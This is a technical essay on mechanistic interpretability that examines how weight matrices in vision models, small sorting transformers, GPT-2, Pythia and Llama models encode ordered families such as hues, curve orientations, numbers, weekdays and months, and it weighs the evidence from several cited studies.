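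A high rank doesn't show that a network learned each hue separately. The matrix in this example multiplies a wave of activity with k cycles round the colour wheel by 1 − 0.8 cos(30° × k), which ranges from 0.2 to 1.8. Because this factor is never zero, the matrix has rank 12, as high as the lookup table's, although two numbers and one rule determine all its entries. Sharpening requires fine detail that a low-rank matrix would discard.

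According to Olah and colleagues, detectors for very different hues inhibit each other in earlier layers. Later layers receive those hues already separated, and inhibition there is mostly between detectors for similar hues.

### From curve to curve

The second matrix connects early curve detectors to those in mixed3b. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) had described this circuit a few months earlier. Each entry in the matrix is a 5 × 5 grid of weights, because the receiver takes input from the sender at 25 neighbouring positions. When the two detectors prefer the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid trace out the curve itself, so small pieces of curve at each point along a longer one help activate the receiver. When they prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative.

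The published matrix shows four input detectors and four output detectors, each set spaced 90° apart. Excitation lies on the main diagonal, and inhibition comes from the detector 180° away. The grid of weights also turns by 90° from one detector to the next. This is better evidence for the rule than a table of single numbers would be, because a whole arrangement of weights has to match after the turn. But a square grid can match itself exactly only when turned by multiples of 90°, so detectors at other spacings can follow the rule only approximately.

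The early curve detectors also respond weakly to curves that face the opposite way, but the detectors in mixed3b don't, probably in part because of the inhibition. If a curve faces up, the early "down" detector is slightly active and slightly excites the later "down" detector, but the early "up" detector is much more active and inhibits the later "down" detector.

Four detectors are too few to show how broad the connections are. If excitation and inhibition were equally strong and detectors at right angles had no net effect on each other, the total weights would be proportional to cos(90° × (i − j)). These weights would form a rank-2 matrix, which is what the plane would give. But a narrow peak at 0° and a narrow trough at 180° would produce the same 16 numbers as the cosine. With more detectors, the two patterns would look different.

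### Why the bands are centred

In both matrices the excitation lies on the main diagonal, so the value passes unchanged from one layer to the next. A red hue is still represented as red, and a curve that faces up is still represented as facing up. T describes how one connection compares with another, and the network never applies it to the value. Rotating the photograph by 90° rotates the pattern of activity in both layers, but the weights between the layers add no further rotation. In the heading network, by contrast, the shifters' connections lie to one side of the diagonal and move the bump.

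An off-diagonal band can also be misleading when the two families detect different things. Another of Olah and colleagues' circuits runs from colour-contrast detectors, which respond to different colours on the two sides of an edge, to line detectors. Neurons that detect one colour above and another below excite a horizontal line detector, whatever the colours are, and neurons that detect a change from left to right inhibit it. If we define a contrast detector's orientation as that of its edge, the positive band has an offset of zero. If we define it as the direction in which the colour changes, the same weights give an offset of 90°. Both definitions are reasonable, and the network doesn't rotate anything in either case, so an offset means a change of value only if the same definition applies to both families.

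### Three checks on the curve detectors

The simplest check in *Zoom In* was to rotate images that strongly activate one curve detector. As the images rotated, that detector's response faded and the detector for the next orientation began to respond. Together, the detectors covered the full circle of orientations. This is good evidence that the neurons detect rotated versions of one feature, which justifies ordering them by orientation, but it doesn't test the connections between them.

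For the second check, Olah and colleagues trained a network loosely modelled on InceptionV1, forcing half the neurons to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half to respond equally at every orientation. They did not tune it, and its accuracy was very poor. Even so, mixed3b contained counterparts of several families from the ordinary network, including curve detectors, boundary detectors and detectors of fur that parts in a particular direction. The prediction that these families would appear could have failed, but the design guaranteed the rotated copies and shared weights. The result is therefore much stronger evidence about which features naturally come in rotated families than about how closely InceptionV1 follows the rule.

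As a third check, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, built the detectors by setting a network's weights by hand, using what they had learned from InceptionV1. Edge filters feed rough line detectors, which feed line and early curve detectors, which feed the final curve detectors. Each stage has rotated copies of roughly the same neuron. On synthetic curves with a range of radii and orientations, the hand-built neurons approximated InceptionV1's.

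The hand-built network shows that copying and rotating a few templates is enough to detect curves. It has around 50,000 parameters, so getting it to work is a demanding test of the explanation. But it does not handle varied colours and textures as the original does, and testing it with curves drawn on a plain background does not reveal this difference. Two networks with different weights can also respond alike. Because the design repeats a template at each orientation, its success is not evidence that InceptionV1 contains one map for all orientations.

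### Clean examples and whole networks

Olah and colleagues say they selected the neurons in both matrices. They picked colour detectors with a straightforward circuit, and note that others respond to a range of hues, such as yellow to red, and have more complex weights. They picked the four curve detectors for their clean weights and even spacing. A family of ten at equal steps of 36° would have no two members 90° apart, so either the family is unevenly spaced or the spacing of the four is approximate. They also warn that some families have "holes" where a copy is missing, and that individual copies may have exceptions in their wiring.

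This is a reasonable way to explain a pattern but a poor way to measure how common or exact it is. There are 210 ways to choose four detectors from ten, and choosing the ones with clean weights makes a clean matrix much more likely. Plotting all the weights between the two families, with their spread, would be more informative, as Cueva and colleagues did for the heading network. The displayed weights are also simplified. *Zoom In* explains that they are the product of two successive sets of weights, ignoring a ReLU between them, and that the curve detectors have many smaller connections whose role is unknown.

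Other researchers have looked for symmetry across whole networks, which avoids choosing neurons by hand. Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, mirrored all the filters in a trained network and searched for a reordering of its neurons that would line the mirrored filters up with the originals. In a network trained to give the same output for an image and its mirror image, almost every first-layer filter was either symmetric or had a mirrored twin. The twins matched less closely in a network whose training data merely included mirrored images. This supports the rule for left–right flips, the only transformation they tested. Flipping a photograph rarely changes what it shows, so flips probably give cleaner results than rotations would.

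In *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights* (2025), Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues averaged all the weight grids in each layer. In many image classifiers the average was close to symmetric under quarter turns and flips, except in the first layer and in some layers where uneven padding at the image's edges distorted it. The symmetry was absent before training and weak in a network trained to count heads. A complete set of rotated copies would produce a symmetric average, but so could unrelated irregular filters whose differences cancel out. A symmetric average is therefore weaker evidence for copies than Bökman and Kahl's matching.

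A theorem also gives reason to expect symmetric weights. In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove that if a network's overall function is equivariant, each of its layers is too, once inactive neurons are left out. The proof assumes that any two sets of weights that compute the same function differ only by harmless changes such as renumbering the neurons. It is an open problem whether this assumption holds for ReLU networks such as InceptionV1. InceptionV1 also isn't exactly equivariant to rotation, so the theorem makes its symmetric circuits less surprising but doesn't fully explain them.

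Bökman and Kahl show that if a ReLU layer is equivariant, the transformation must act on its neurons by reordering them, possibly with some positive rescaling. This fits the families of copied neurons in InceptionV1. But a lookup table for "add two" also reorders 12 neurons by shifting them two places, so a symmetric layer does not have to represent orientation in a plane.

### Curve latents between the neurons

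Some orientations seemed to be missing from the curve family only because earlier work had looked at individual neurons. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers. In mixed3b, some latents closely matched known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations that the network represented only with combinations of neurons. One neuron that responded to curves in two very different orientations split mainly into three latents, one for each orientation and one for both. The latent for both weakened when Gorton increased the penalty on activity, so it may be an artifact of the autoencoder.

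Gorton presents these results as examples and does not report connections between the latents, so it is still unclear whether the additional detectors follow the same weight rule.

A later method finds the families automatically. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), Gorton trained a dictionary that takes the network's response to one image and predicts its responses to 16 rotations of that image and the mirror image of each rotation. Each latent therefore has 32 output directions, one for each version of the image. Two latents belong to the same family if rearranging one latent's directions makes them match the other's. The latents formed clusters that largely matched the families researchers had already proposed.

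Gorton also compared each latent's 32 directions with one another. For a curve latent, the directions matched only after a full turn. For a line latent, the table of comparisons had two extra diagonals, offset by 180°, because a line looks the same after half a turn. The table contains no connections, although the extra diagonals resemble shifted bands in a connection matrix.

*Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests more directly whether one map can describe a rotation. For three image models, the researchers learned a transformation that predicts how a layer's activations change when the input image rotates. The transformation explained more than 97 per cent of the resulting variance in every model. This is much closer to a single geometric map than anything in the InceptionV1 matrices. However, the map describes the effect of rotating the input, and the result does not show that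 any layer applies it.

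## Number comparison in small transformers and GPT-2

A network can compare two numbers without changing either. If it picks out every number larger than the current one, its connection matrix should show a filled triangle, whereas adding a fixed amount would produce a narrow band.

To sort a list, a network must find the smallest number larger than the current one. After 3 that may be 4 or 40, so no fixed offset gives the answer. A matrix can handle this if the values in each row are highest just past the diagonal and then decline. On a plot, its strongest entries look like a band for "add one". Removing 4 from a list that contains 3 and 5 distinguishes the two methods, because after 3 a network that adds one still outputs 4, while a network that compares outputs 5. It can output 5 only because of the weaker entries further from the diagonal, which are easy to overlook on a plot.

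### A transformer that sorts lists

Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained very small transformers to sort lists of numbers. They based the design on a puzzle Callum McDougall set for other researchers in 2023. The model has one layer of attention, usually with two heads, and nothing else between input and output. Its input is a list of ten different numbers from 0 to 50, then a separator, then the same numbers in order. It learns to predict each number in the sorted part from everything before it.

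The ordered families here are the numbers themselves. Each number is a single token with its own learned vector, called its embedding, so the researcher needs neither a dictionary nor tuning curves. Multiplying the embeddings through a head's weights gives two matrices with one row and one column per token:

QK = W_E W_Q W_Kᵀ W_Eᵀ

OV = W_E W_V W_O W_U

W_E holds the embeddings, W_U converts the residual stream into a score for each possible next token, and W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O are the head's own weights. The QK entry in row i and column j determines how strongly the head attends to number j when the current number is i. The same entry in the OV matrix is how much attending to number i raises the score of number j as the next token.

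In the trained models, the QK matrix has higher values above the diagonal than below it. Each number attends to larger numbers, most strongly to the nearest ones. The OV matrix has high values on its diagonal, so the head copies whatever it attends to. *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists* (Bagiński and Kolly, 2023) found the same preference for larger, closer numbers in an earlier sorting model, most clearly when the model had a single head.

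Suppose an idealised head is sorting the list 8, 3, 5. It gives a number d larger than the current one an attention score of 12 − 2d, and everything else a score of 0. In the separator's row, the smallest number scores highest, so the first output is 3. The input is now 8, 3, 5, the separator and 3. From 3, the 5 scores 8 and the 8 scores 2. Attention is proportional to the exponential of the score, so the 5 gets about 99.7 per cent of the attention, and the OV matrix copies 5 to the output. From 5, the 8 scores 6 and everything else scores 0, so the 8 gets about 99 per cent and is the next output.

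### Close numbers and distant numbers

The slope of each row determines how well the head separates close candidates. Urdshals and Urdshals give the example of a sorted list that contains 10, 12 and 15. If the current number is 10 and the row declines steadily, the scores of 12 and 15 differ by three times the slope, and in the idealised head 12 gets about 400 times as much attention as 15. If the list contained 13 instead of 15, the scores of 12 and 13 would differ by only the slope, and 12 would get about seven times as much attention as 13.

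A steeper row would separate close numbers better, but it would reach zero at a smaller gap. The idealised row already reaches zero six places above the current number, so the head would fail on any larger gap. With weights of limited size, a row that covers 50 numbers can't be very steep.

The slope a model learns seems to suit its training data. Urdshals and Urdshals measured the average slope in each trained model, relative to the overall size of its QK weights, and multiplied it by the average gap between neighbours in the sorted training lists. The product stayed close to 0.5 while the average gap varied about tenfold. They did not alter a trained model's slopes to test whether this changed which gap sizes it handled best, so the explanation rests on this correlation.

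Even so, when three numbers are close together, the QK matrix often makes the first attend to the third instead of the second. The model usually gets the right answer anyway, which the QK matrix alone wouldn't predict. This is because McDougall's version of the OV matrix does slightly more than copy. Attending to a number also raises the scores of numbers just below it and lowers the scores of those just above it. Suppose this extra effect is half as strong as the copying, and the head gives 45 per cent of its attention to the second number and 55 per cent to the third. The second number then scores 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.725, and the third scores 0.55 − 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.325. The extra effect moves the prediction towards smaller numbers, much as the shifters in the heading network move the bump.

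### Scoring the symmetry

Sorting should work the same way around 10 as around 40, since only the difference between two numbers matters. The two researchers therefore expected the matrices to be approximately shift-only, except near the ends of the range. In an earlier account of these models, from 2024, they measured this with a score that they called translational symmetry. It compares each entry with the average of two neighbours, first across the diagonal and then along it:

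across = |W(i, j) − ½[W(i−1, j+1) + W(i+1, j−1)]|

along = |W(i, j) − ½[W(i−1, j−1) + W(i+1, j+1)]|

The score is the sum of (across − along) over all entries except those at the edges, divided by the number of entries and by W̄, the matrix's average value. It is high when entries change little along the diagonals and a lot from one diagonal to the next. Nearly uniform matrices and random noise both score about zero, because their entries change about as much along the diagonals as across them.

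In a perfectly shift-only matrix, "along" is zero everywhere, but "across" depends on the pattern. For a single diagonal of ones, "across" is 1 on the diagonal and ½ two places to either side. For a triangle of ones, it is ½ on the four diagonals nearest the edge of the triangle and zero elsewhere. For a matrix whose entries rise steadily with j − i, it is zero everywhere, because every entry equals the average of its neighbours. This last matrix is a perfectly regular comparison but gets the same score as noise. The score therefore detects stripes and sharp edges but can miss a smooth comparison.

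A reader objected that a difference between values has no obvious meaning here. QK takes two embeddings and returns a number, and because each token has its own embedding, nothing requires the embedding of 11 to be one step away from that of 10. The researchers replied that the score concerns relations between tokens, and that if the matrix is symmetric, 10 relates to 12 as 11 relates to 13. They agreed that the formula was somewhat arbitrary, but expected similar results from using the standard deviation along and across the diagonals.

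The reply is right about the matrix, but it doesn't give the score any geometric meaning. The embeddings have 96 dimensions, so all 52 token embeddings could be perpendicular to each other. Each head's matrices can have rank up to 48, so a head could store a near-exact lookup table for the same rule and still score well.

The stripes also appeared too late to explain the sorting. The one-head model reached full accuracy at around step 100 of training, but stripes parallel to the diagonal appeared in its OV matrix only at around step 1,000. The symmetry score kept rising for most of the remaining training. The researchers speculated that the stripes are a simpler replacement for the earlier, noisier pattern. In two-head models, the score reached about 1.75 with standard training but only about 0.35 without layer normalisation, which rescales the activations, and weight decay, which pulls the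 weights towards zero. Both models sorted with full accuracy.

Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) track the combined rank of the QK and OV matrices instead of this score. They also estimate the model's complexity from how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. The rank fell during normal training but not when weight decay was removed, so the fall may reflect weight decay more than sorting. In a model without layer normalisation, the rank dropped sharply while accuracy was only about 20 per cent, so a low rank can come from a simple pattern that doesn't sort correctly.

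### Two heads that share the range

In the standard two-head model, neither head shows the whole pattern. Early in training, the two heads copy overlapping sets of numbers. Later they divide the range into separate stretches, and each head's OV diagonal is positive only on its own stretches. In McDougall's model, for example, one head handled roughly 28 to 37 and the other most of the remaining numbers. The QK matrices also become patchy, because a head's attention matters mainly for the numbers it copies.

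Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that this division helps with the slope, since a row that covers a short stretch can be steeper than one that covers the whole range. In support, they found that models trained on lists with wider gaps divided the range into longer stretches. The estimated complexity also fell when the heads divided the range, even without weight decay.

The two heads divide the work, so their OV matrices show the full diagonal only when placed side by side. Either matrix alone has a broken diagonal, which could wrongly suggest that the model copies only some numbers. Adding the QK matrices together is less useful, because each head distributes its attention separately.

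The pattern also fades far from the diagonal because training data is lacking there. Urdshals and Urdshals divided the active parts of the two QK matrices into nine regions. The five regions that touch the diagonal covered about 99 per cent of the cases in training, and the average loss there was between 0.02 and 0.04. The other four matter only when the next number is much larger than the current one, which is rare in a list of ten. The model can fail on lists with such large jumps. Three of these four regions occurred in the data, with losses between 0.30 and 0.62, and in two of the four the rows sloped the wrong way on average.

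The mechanism the model learns can depend on the training lists. When the average gap was 2.2 with little variation, the two-head model first divided the range between its heads, then abandoned the division. One head learned to copy every number, while the other developed a negative OV diagonal across the whole range, a pattern called copy-suppression. Replacing the suppressing head's output with its average left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss slightly, so this head only adjusts the effect of the other. Its negative diagonal made the model slightly more confident in correct answers, even though such a diagonal appears to steer the model away from a number.

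Models trained on lists with an average gap of about 5 used one head almost exclusively when the variance of the gaps was below about 7. They used copy-suppression when the variance was between 7.6 and 10.5, and divided the range when it was higher. All of these models sort lists, and they differ in training data rather than design, so the lack of a clean band in a head is weak evidence that the model doesn't compare numbers.

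### Later years in GPT-2

GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, compares numbers in a different place. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave it sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and looked at which two digits it predicted next. On average, the total probability of years after the start year was 82 percentage points higher than that of the other years.

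To find the components responsible, they changed the start year to end in 01 and gave this altered input only to chosen components. A component that normally favours years after 32 then favours years after 01, which makes the predictions worse. They found a few attention heads in the middle and later layers, and the MLPs of the last four layers (8 to 11). An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each position separately, through a set of neurons. When only this circuit received the real start year, the model kept about nine-tenths of its performance.

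They then multiplied each component's output by the model's output weights, to see which years it favoured. The resulting plots have the start year on one axis and the predicted year on the other. Strictly speaking, they aren't connection matrices, because they show a component's total output on each prompt, including the effects of everything earlier in the network. But they show clearly which components copy and which compare:

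| Component | Pattern in the plot | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | Diagonal | Copy the start year to the end of the sentence |
| MLP 8 | Diagonal, no triangle | Mainly supplies the later MLPs |
| MLPs 9 and 10 | Upper triangle | Favour every year after the start year |
| MLP 11 | About the first 50 years after the start year | Favours later years within a limit |

The altered-input experiments fit these roles. Changing MLP 8's direct effect on the output lowered performance by 14 per cent, while changing its effect through later MLPs lowered it by 39 per cent. For MLP 10, changing the direct effect lowered performance by 56 per cent, and changing the effect through later MLPs lowered it by 16 per cent.

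In the sorting model, the QK matrix can do the comparison because all the candidates are already in the list and the head only has to select one. GPT-2's prompt contains no candidate end years, so its attention heads only copy the start year, and the MLPs do the comparison by producing a score for every possible end year.

Each neuron promotes a fixed set of years, and its activation only changes the strength of that effect. Its plot therefore has rank 1, so no single neuron produces the triangle. A perfectly sharp triangle has almost as many independent rows as there are years, so producing one takes nearly one neuron per year. Hanna and colleagues found that the ten most important of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons together produced a rough triangle, and that the top 100 or 200 produced a much clearer one.

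These results don't establish whether GPT-2 uses the geometry of numbers. The activations entering the MLPs are ordered by start year when projected onto their two main directions of variation, but removing the directions found this way changed performance very little. Removing all the information about the year that a linear method could extract from the heads' output reduced the model's margin only from 82 to 65 percentage points. Hanna and colleagues say the circuit could work as a lookup table, in which the heads pass on the start year and the MLPs favour a memorised set of later years.

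The model's mistakes also suggest that it does something more limited than general comparison. For "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", it still predicts later years, using the same circuit. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", it repeats 32. If the model compared positions on a number line, it could reverse the comparison by changing only a sign, but it might have a number line and still not have learned when to reverse the comparison.

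### Comparison along one line

Much smaller models give better evidence for such a line. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) trained one-layer transformers on a hidden order of 10, 15 or 20 items. The models compared only neighbouring items in training but were tested on pairs further apart, so they had to combine the local comparisons into one order to succeed. Psychologists call this transitive inference and test it in children and animals.

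As the models learned to handle distant pairs, their embeddings moved close to a single line that followed the hidden order. With 15 items, an item's position along the line correlated with its rank at 0.96. Both the line and the accuracy on distant pairs deteriorated with further training, so Singh reports results from the point of highest accuracy.

Singh explains the line with a simplified model. Suppose each item i gets a score s_i, equal to the component of its embedding along a fixed direction, and the network ranks the item with the higher score later. Training requires each score to exceed the previous one by at least a margin γ, and weight decay favours short embeddings. Any part of an embedding that points in another direction adds length without affecting the score, so the shortest solution puts all the items on one line, at equal intervals of γ. The entry that compares items i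 and j is then

W_ij = s_j − s_i = γ(j − i).

This matrix is shift-only and has rank 2, but it has no band. It is zero on the diagonal, and its entries grow steadily towards the corners. Comparing two positions on a line means subtracting them, and the result is largest for items furthest apart. The trained models were also more confident in their answers for more distant pairs. People and animals show a similar pattern, which psychologists call the symbolic distance effect.

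But a line can't produce the sorting model's QK matrix. If each number is a point (1, t), any score a QK matrix gives the pair i and j has the form a + bi + cj + dij. Along any row, i is fixed, so the score changes at a constant rate with j. It can't jump just after the diagonal and then decline, as it must to pick out the next larger number. The sorting model therefore needs embeddings that spread over more dimensions, either along a curve or as separate entries in a table. When Claude 3.5 Haiku detects line breaks, a shifted match between two curves produces a peak near the limit.

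The trained embeddings weren't quite evenly spaced, with items at the two ends further from their neighbours than items in the middle. Singh attributes this to the end items having only one neighbour each, but the simplified model already accounts for that and still gives equal spacing. A more likely reason is that ordinary training favours gaps wider than the minimum, and a wide gap carries a smaller penalty at the ends. Widening a gap in the middle pushes many items outwards and lengthens all their embeddings, while widening the last gap mostly moves one item. Because of the uneven spacing, the matrix is only approximately shift-only, and a pair near the end gets a larger entry than a pair in the middle that is the same number of positions apart.

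Singh also looked for lines in Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open-weight language model. Position along one of the main directions of variation correlated with order at about 0.81 for the digits 0 to 9 and 0.41 for the months. The result for months is weak, since 12 randomly placed items would do at least as well about one time in five. Months also form a circle rather than a line. The directions for digits, months and size adjectives were nearly perpendicular, so the model doesn't seem to have one shared line for order. Singh did not test whether moving items along these lines changed the model's comparisons, in Qwen or in the small transformers.

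## Attention heads that output the next item in a sequence

To continue a list of weekdays that ends in "Monday", a model has to move forward by exactly one step, whereas any later year is acceptable when GPT-2 completes "from the year 1732 to the year 17". In a sorted connection matrix, the one-step move should produce a band one place off the main diagonal. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found attention heads that take this step, which they called successor heads, in language models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models. A single head can turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", "January" into "February" and "3" into "4".

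With weekdays, it is hard to tell whether a network uses a rule or a lookup table. There are only seven, so a network could easily memorise the pairs of consecutive days, which would produce the same band as applying a rule.

### The effective OV matrix

To find these heads, Gould and colleagues computed a table for each attention head, which they call its effective OV circuit:

W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E)

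Read from right to left, the product follows a token through the model. As in the list-sorting model, W_E holds the embeddings, W_OV determines what the head writes when it attends to the token, and W_U gives each possible next token a score, or logit. The extra factor, MLP₀, is the first-layer MLP, which transforms each embedding before the head reads it. The resulting table has one column per input token and one row per output token. The calculation leaves out all other layers, so it shows only the head's direct effect on the output.

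MLP₀ prepares the token for the head but doesn't produce the next item. When Gould and colleagues estimated the model's top prediction from MLP₀'s output alone, it was the next item less than 1 per cent of the time. After "Sunday", for example, the top prediction was "morning".

"Successor Heads: Recurring, Interpretable Attention Heads In The Wild" tests each head on eight kinds of sequence: the numbers 1 to 200, number words up to "twenty", ordinals up to "tenth", weekdays, months, the abbreviations of both, and letters. A head counts as a successor head if, for more than half the tokens in the dataset, it scores the token's successor higher than every other item in the same sequence. In Pythia-1.4B, one head in layer 12 scored about eight times as high as the next best head.

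This test checks only which item in the sequence scores highest. It doesn't measure the margin over the other items or the scores of tokens outside the sequence. A head can also pass overall while failing on every weekday.

### Seven days in a table

A perfect successor head would have its highest weekday scores where this table has a 1:

| Output | Mon in | Tue in | Wed in | Thu in | Fri in | Sat in | Sun in |
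|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tue | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thu | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fri | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sun | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Six of the entries form a band just below the main diagonal. The seventh, from Sunday to Monday, is in the top right corner, where the band wraps around.

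With exactly these numbers, the table is a lookup table of rank 7. If the days were instead evenly spaced around a circle and the head rotated them by a seventh of a turn, the entries would be cos(51.4° × (i − j − 1)) and the rank would be 2. Each column would have a 1 at the successor and 0.62 on either side of it. The lookup head and the rotation head would both score perfectly on the test.

The corner entry, which connects Sunday to Monday, would distinguish a circle from a line. A head that placed the days at 1 to 7 on a line and added one would send Sunday to 8, which isn't a day. Gould and colleagues count Monday as the successor of Sunday and January as the successor of December, while their other sequences don't wrap around. But Sunday is only one of the seven columns, so a head could get it wrong and still have a high score for days of the week.

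### Features for the last digit

A head's ability to handle many sequences is weak evidence that it follows a general rule, because one OV matrix can hold several lists. The presence of successor heads in many models is no stronger evidence, since it shows that training often produces them but not how they work.

Gould and colleagues found stronger evidence in the head's input. They trained sparse autoencoders with 512 latents on the output of MLP₀ in Pythia-1.4B, using mainly the numbers from 0 to 500. For each number, they looked for the latent whose removal most reduced the probability of the successor. Numbers with the same last digit often shared this latent. On average, 58.5 per cent of the numbers ending in a given digit shared the most common one. They averaged over 100 training runs to obtain ten features, f₀ to f₉, one for each last digit.

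Passing a feature through the head gives the highest scores to numbers ending in the next digit. For f₃, these are 4, 14, 24 and so on. A plot of the ten features against the numbers therefore has parallel shifted bands, ten places apart. The features don't seem to be an artifact of the autoencoder, because several of the most important neurons in MLP₀ also fire once every ten numbers.

This is evidence against a list with a separate entry for every number, but it is consistent with a list of ten entries, running from "0 gives 1" to "9 gives 0". It is also consistent with the ten features lying on a circle that the head rotates by 36°. In either case, the head also needs the tens digit to choose between 14 and 24, and it has to change that digit after 19.

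A rule that adds one to the last digit can't explain the wrap from Sunday to Monday or from December to January either. Sunday is the seventh day, so the rule would give an eighth day, which doesn't exist. December is the twelfth month, so the rule would change its last digit from 2 to 3, which corresponds to March.

### Transfer between sequences

Gould and colleagues tested whether the model's representations of "5", "fifth" and "May" have anything in common, which they wouldn't need to if each sequence had its own list. They trained a linear probe to predict the last digit of numbers written in digits, then tested it on number words, ordinals, Roman numerals, months and days. The probe was right for 94 of the 102 tokens and wrong for January, December, Friday, Saturday, Sunday, V, X and XV.

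The probe shows that many sequences share a code for position, but it only reads the head's input. In another experiment, the researchers edited that input before applying the head. They took the MLP₀ output for "fifth", subtracted f₅ and added f₇. The top ordinal in the head's output was "eighth", which is correct for "seventh". They had derived both features from numbers written in digits, so we wouldn't expect this result if digits and ordinals were stored as separate lists.

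The reported success rates for edits that raise the last digit are 89 per cent for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53 per cent for months. The grid of results suggests that these rates include cases where the edit replaces a feature with itself, which changes nothing. Without those cases, the rate for months is about 40 per cent. From January to May, no edit moved the month forward by more than two places. Months also needed an edit twice as strong as the other sequences.

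In a more ambitious test, Gould and colleagues fitted two linear maps to split each token's vector into a part for its position in a sequence and a part for the kind of sequence. Adding the position part of "February" to the kind part of "Monday" should then give "Tuesday". This worked for every pair of tokens they had held out of the fitting. It also worked for Roman numerals, a sequence they had left out entirely. For example, the position part of "IV" combined with the kind part of "January" gave "April". They report that only I, V and X failed, which are also single letters. V came out as "second", "Tuesday" and "February", probably because it is the 22nd letter and 22 ends in 2.

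Transfer was much less reliable after the head had acted. Combined vectors from the original sequences gave the right successor 90 per cent of the time, but those using Roman numerals did so only 12.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent by chance. Many of the errors had the right position but the wrong kind of word. For example, combining "VI" with "one" gave "seventh" instead of "seven". So the increment often carried over, but the head also seems to use details that the two maps don't separate properly.

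Together, these tests are good evidence against entirely separate lists for numbers, ordinals and months, but much weaker evidence against any list at all. If "5", "fifth" and "May" share a code for position 5, a single stored pair, "5 gives 6", would work for all three.

The evidence for a shared mechanism is weakest for weekdays. Steering with the last-digit features failed on them, and passing those features through the head gave no clear diagonal for days. A probe for last digits identified only Monday to Thursday. A probe trained on numbers to find the remainder after division by 7 got every weekday wrong, so it gave no evidence that weekdays use features with a period of seven instead. Weekdays share some of the position code, since the Roman numeral test produced the right days, but their successors could still come from seven stored pairs.

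### A preference for later items

Successor heads also deviate from a clean shifted diagonal. When the input is "fourth", "fifth" scores highest, but later ordinals such as "eighth" also tend to score higher than earlier ones such as "second". Gould and colleagues call this a greater-than bias. The matrix therefore looks like a filled triangle with its highest values along the edge, similar to the attention scores in the list-sorting model.

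The bias explains why the feature edits worked poorly when they lowered a digit. In two-thirds of such cases for the numbers 20 to 29, the head favoured a number ten higher than intended. Changing the last digit of 35 to 3, for instance, made the head favour numbers in the forties rather than the thirties. The last-digit features don't have this bias, so the head must also use other information about the size of the number.

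A bias toward later items is compatible with a shift-only matrix on a line, but not on a circle. Sunday is last in the list of weekdays, so a general preference for later days doesn't favor Monday after Sunday. A rotation would treat the step from Sunday to Monday like the other six.

### How much the models rely on these heads

A shifted band in the effective OV matrix shows what a head would write if it attended to a given token, but the model may not depend on that output. Gould and colleagues therefore measured how much worse Pythia-1.4B's predictions became on 128 passages of ordinary text when they replaced the head's direct contribution with its value on other text. Successor predictions accounted for 33 per cent of the benefit the head had provided. Another 11 per cent came from acronyms, such as "MR" after "Medical Research Council Technology (", a use that would not appear in a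 matrix sorted by weekday or number. In each of 64 prompts containing numbered lists, the successor head contributed more than any other head to the correct next number.

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, removed heads from the circuits that two models use to continue sequences. They measured the model's preference for the next item over the last one shown:

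| Successor head removed | Drop for numerals | Drop for number words | Drop for months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, head 9.1 | 35% | 28% | 43% |
| Llama-2-7B, head 20.17 | 57% | 40% | 27% |

One head therefore matters for three kinds of sequence in each model. But in GPT-2 Small, removing the MLP in layer 9 caused a drop of more than 90 per cent. For most prompts, the correct answer also became the model's top prediction only after that MLP. Lan and colleagues conclude that the MLP probably does most of the computation that finds the next item, while the head strengthens the answer or acts as a backup. GPT-2 Small's successor head may well have a clean shifted diagonal, but the model seems to compute much of the step from one item to the next outside that head.

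### Weekday sums in Llama-3.1-8B

A larger model can also answer questions where the step varies, such as "What day is three days after Friday?" In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B does this by adding numbers. For "six months after August", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. They found that the model also stores the weekdays on a circle, but it doesn't get the answer by rotating them through a different angle for each number of days.

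They located the sum by copying part of the model's activations from one prompt into another. When they copied it from the question about August into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to output 14. Across such tests, it output the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60 per cent of the time, and never a month. The neurons that mattered most for weekdays were also among the 28 that mattered most for ordinary addition. The model had combined the two inputs by layer 18, but a circle for the resulting day or month became reliably visible at the position where the model gives its answer only in layers 22 to 25.

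The findings of Feucht and colleagues are much better evidence for a shared mechanism than the successor heads are, because the same neurons and intermediate sums serve several tasks. They support a shared addition step, but not a rotation of the weekday circle. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse how the model converts the sum back to a day or month, and that step could still be a stored list. The model's mistakes are consistent with a separate conversion step. It answered 92 per cent of weekday questions correctly when adding at most seven days. Most errors on such short additions, counting weekdays, months and hours together, came when the answer wrapped round. When it got a month question wrong, its internal sum was still correct in 63 per cent of tests.

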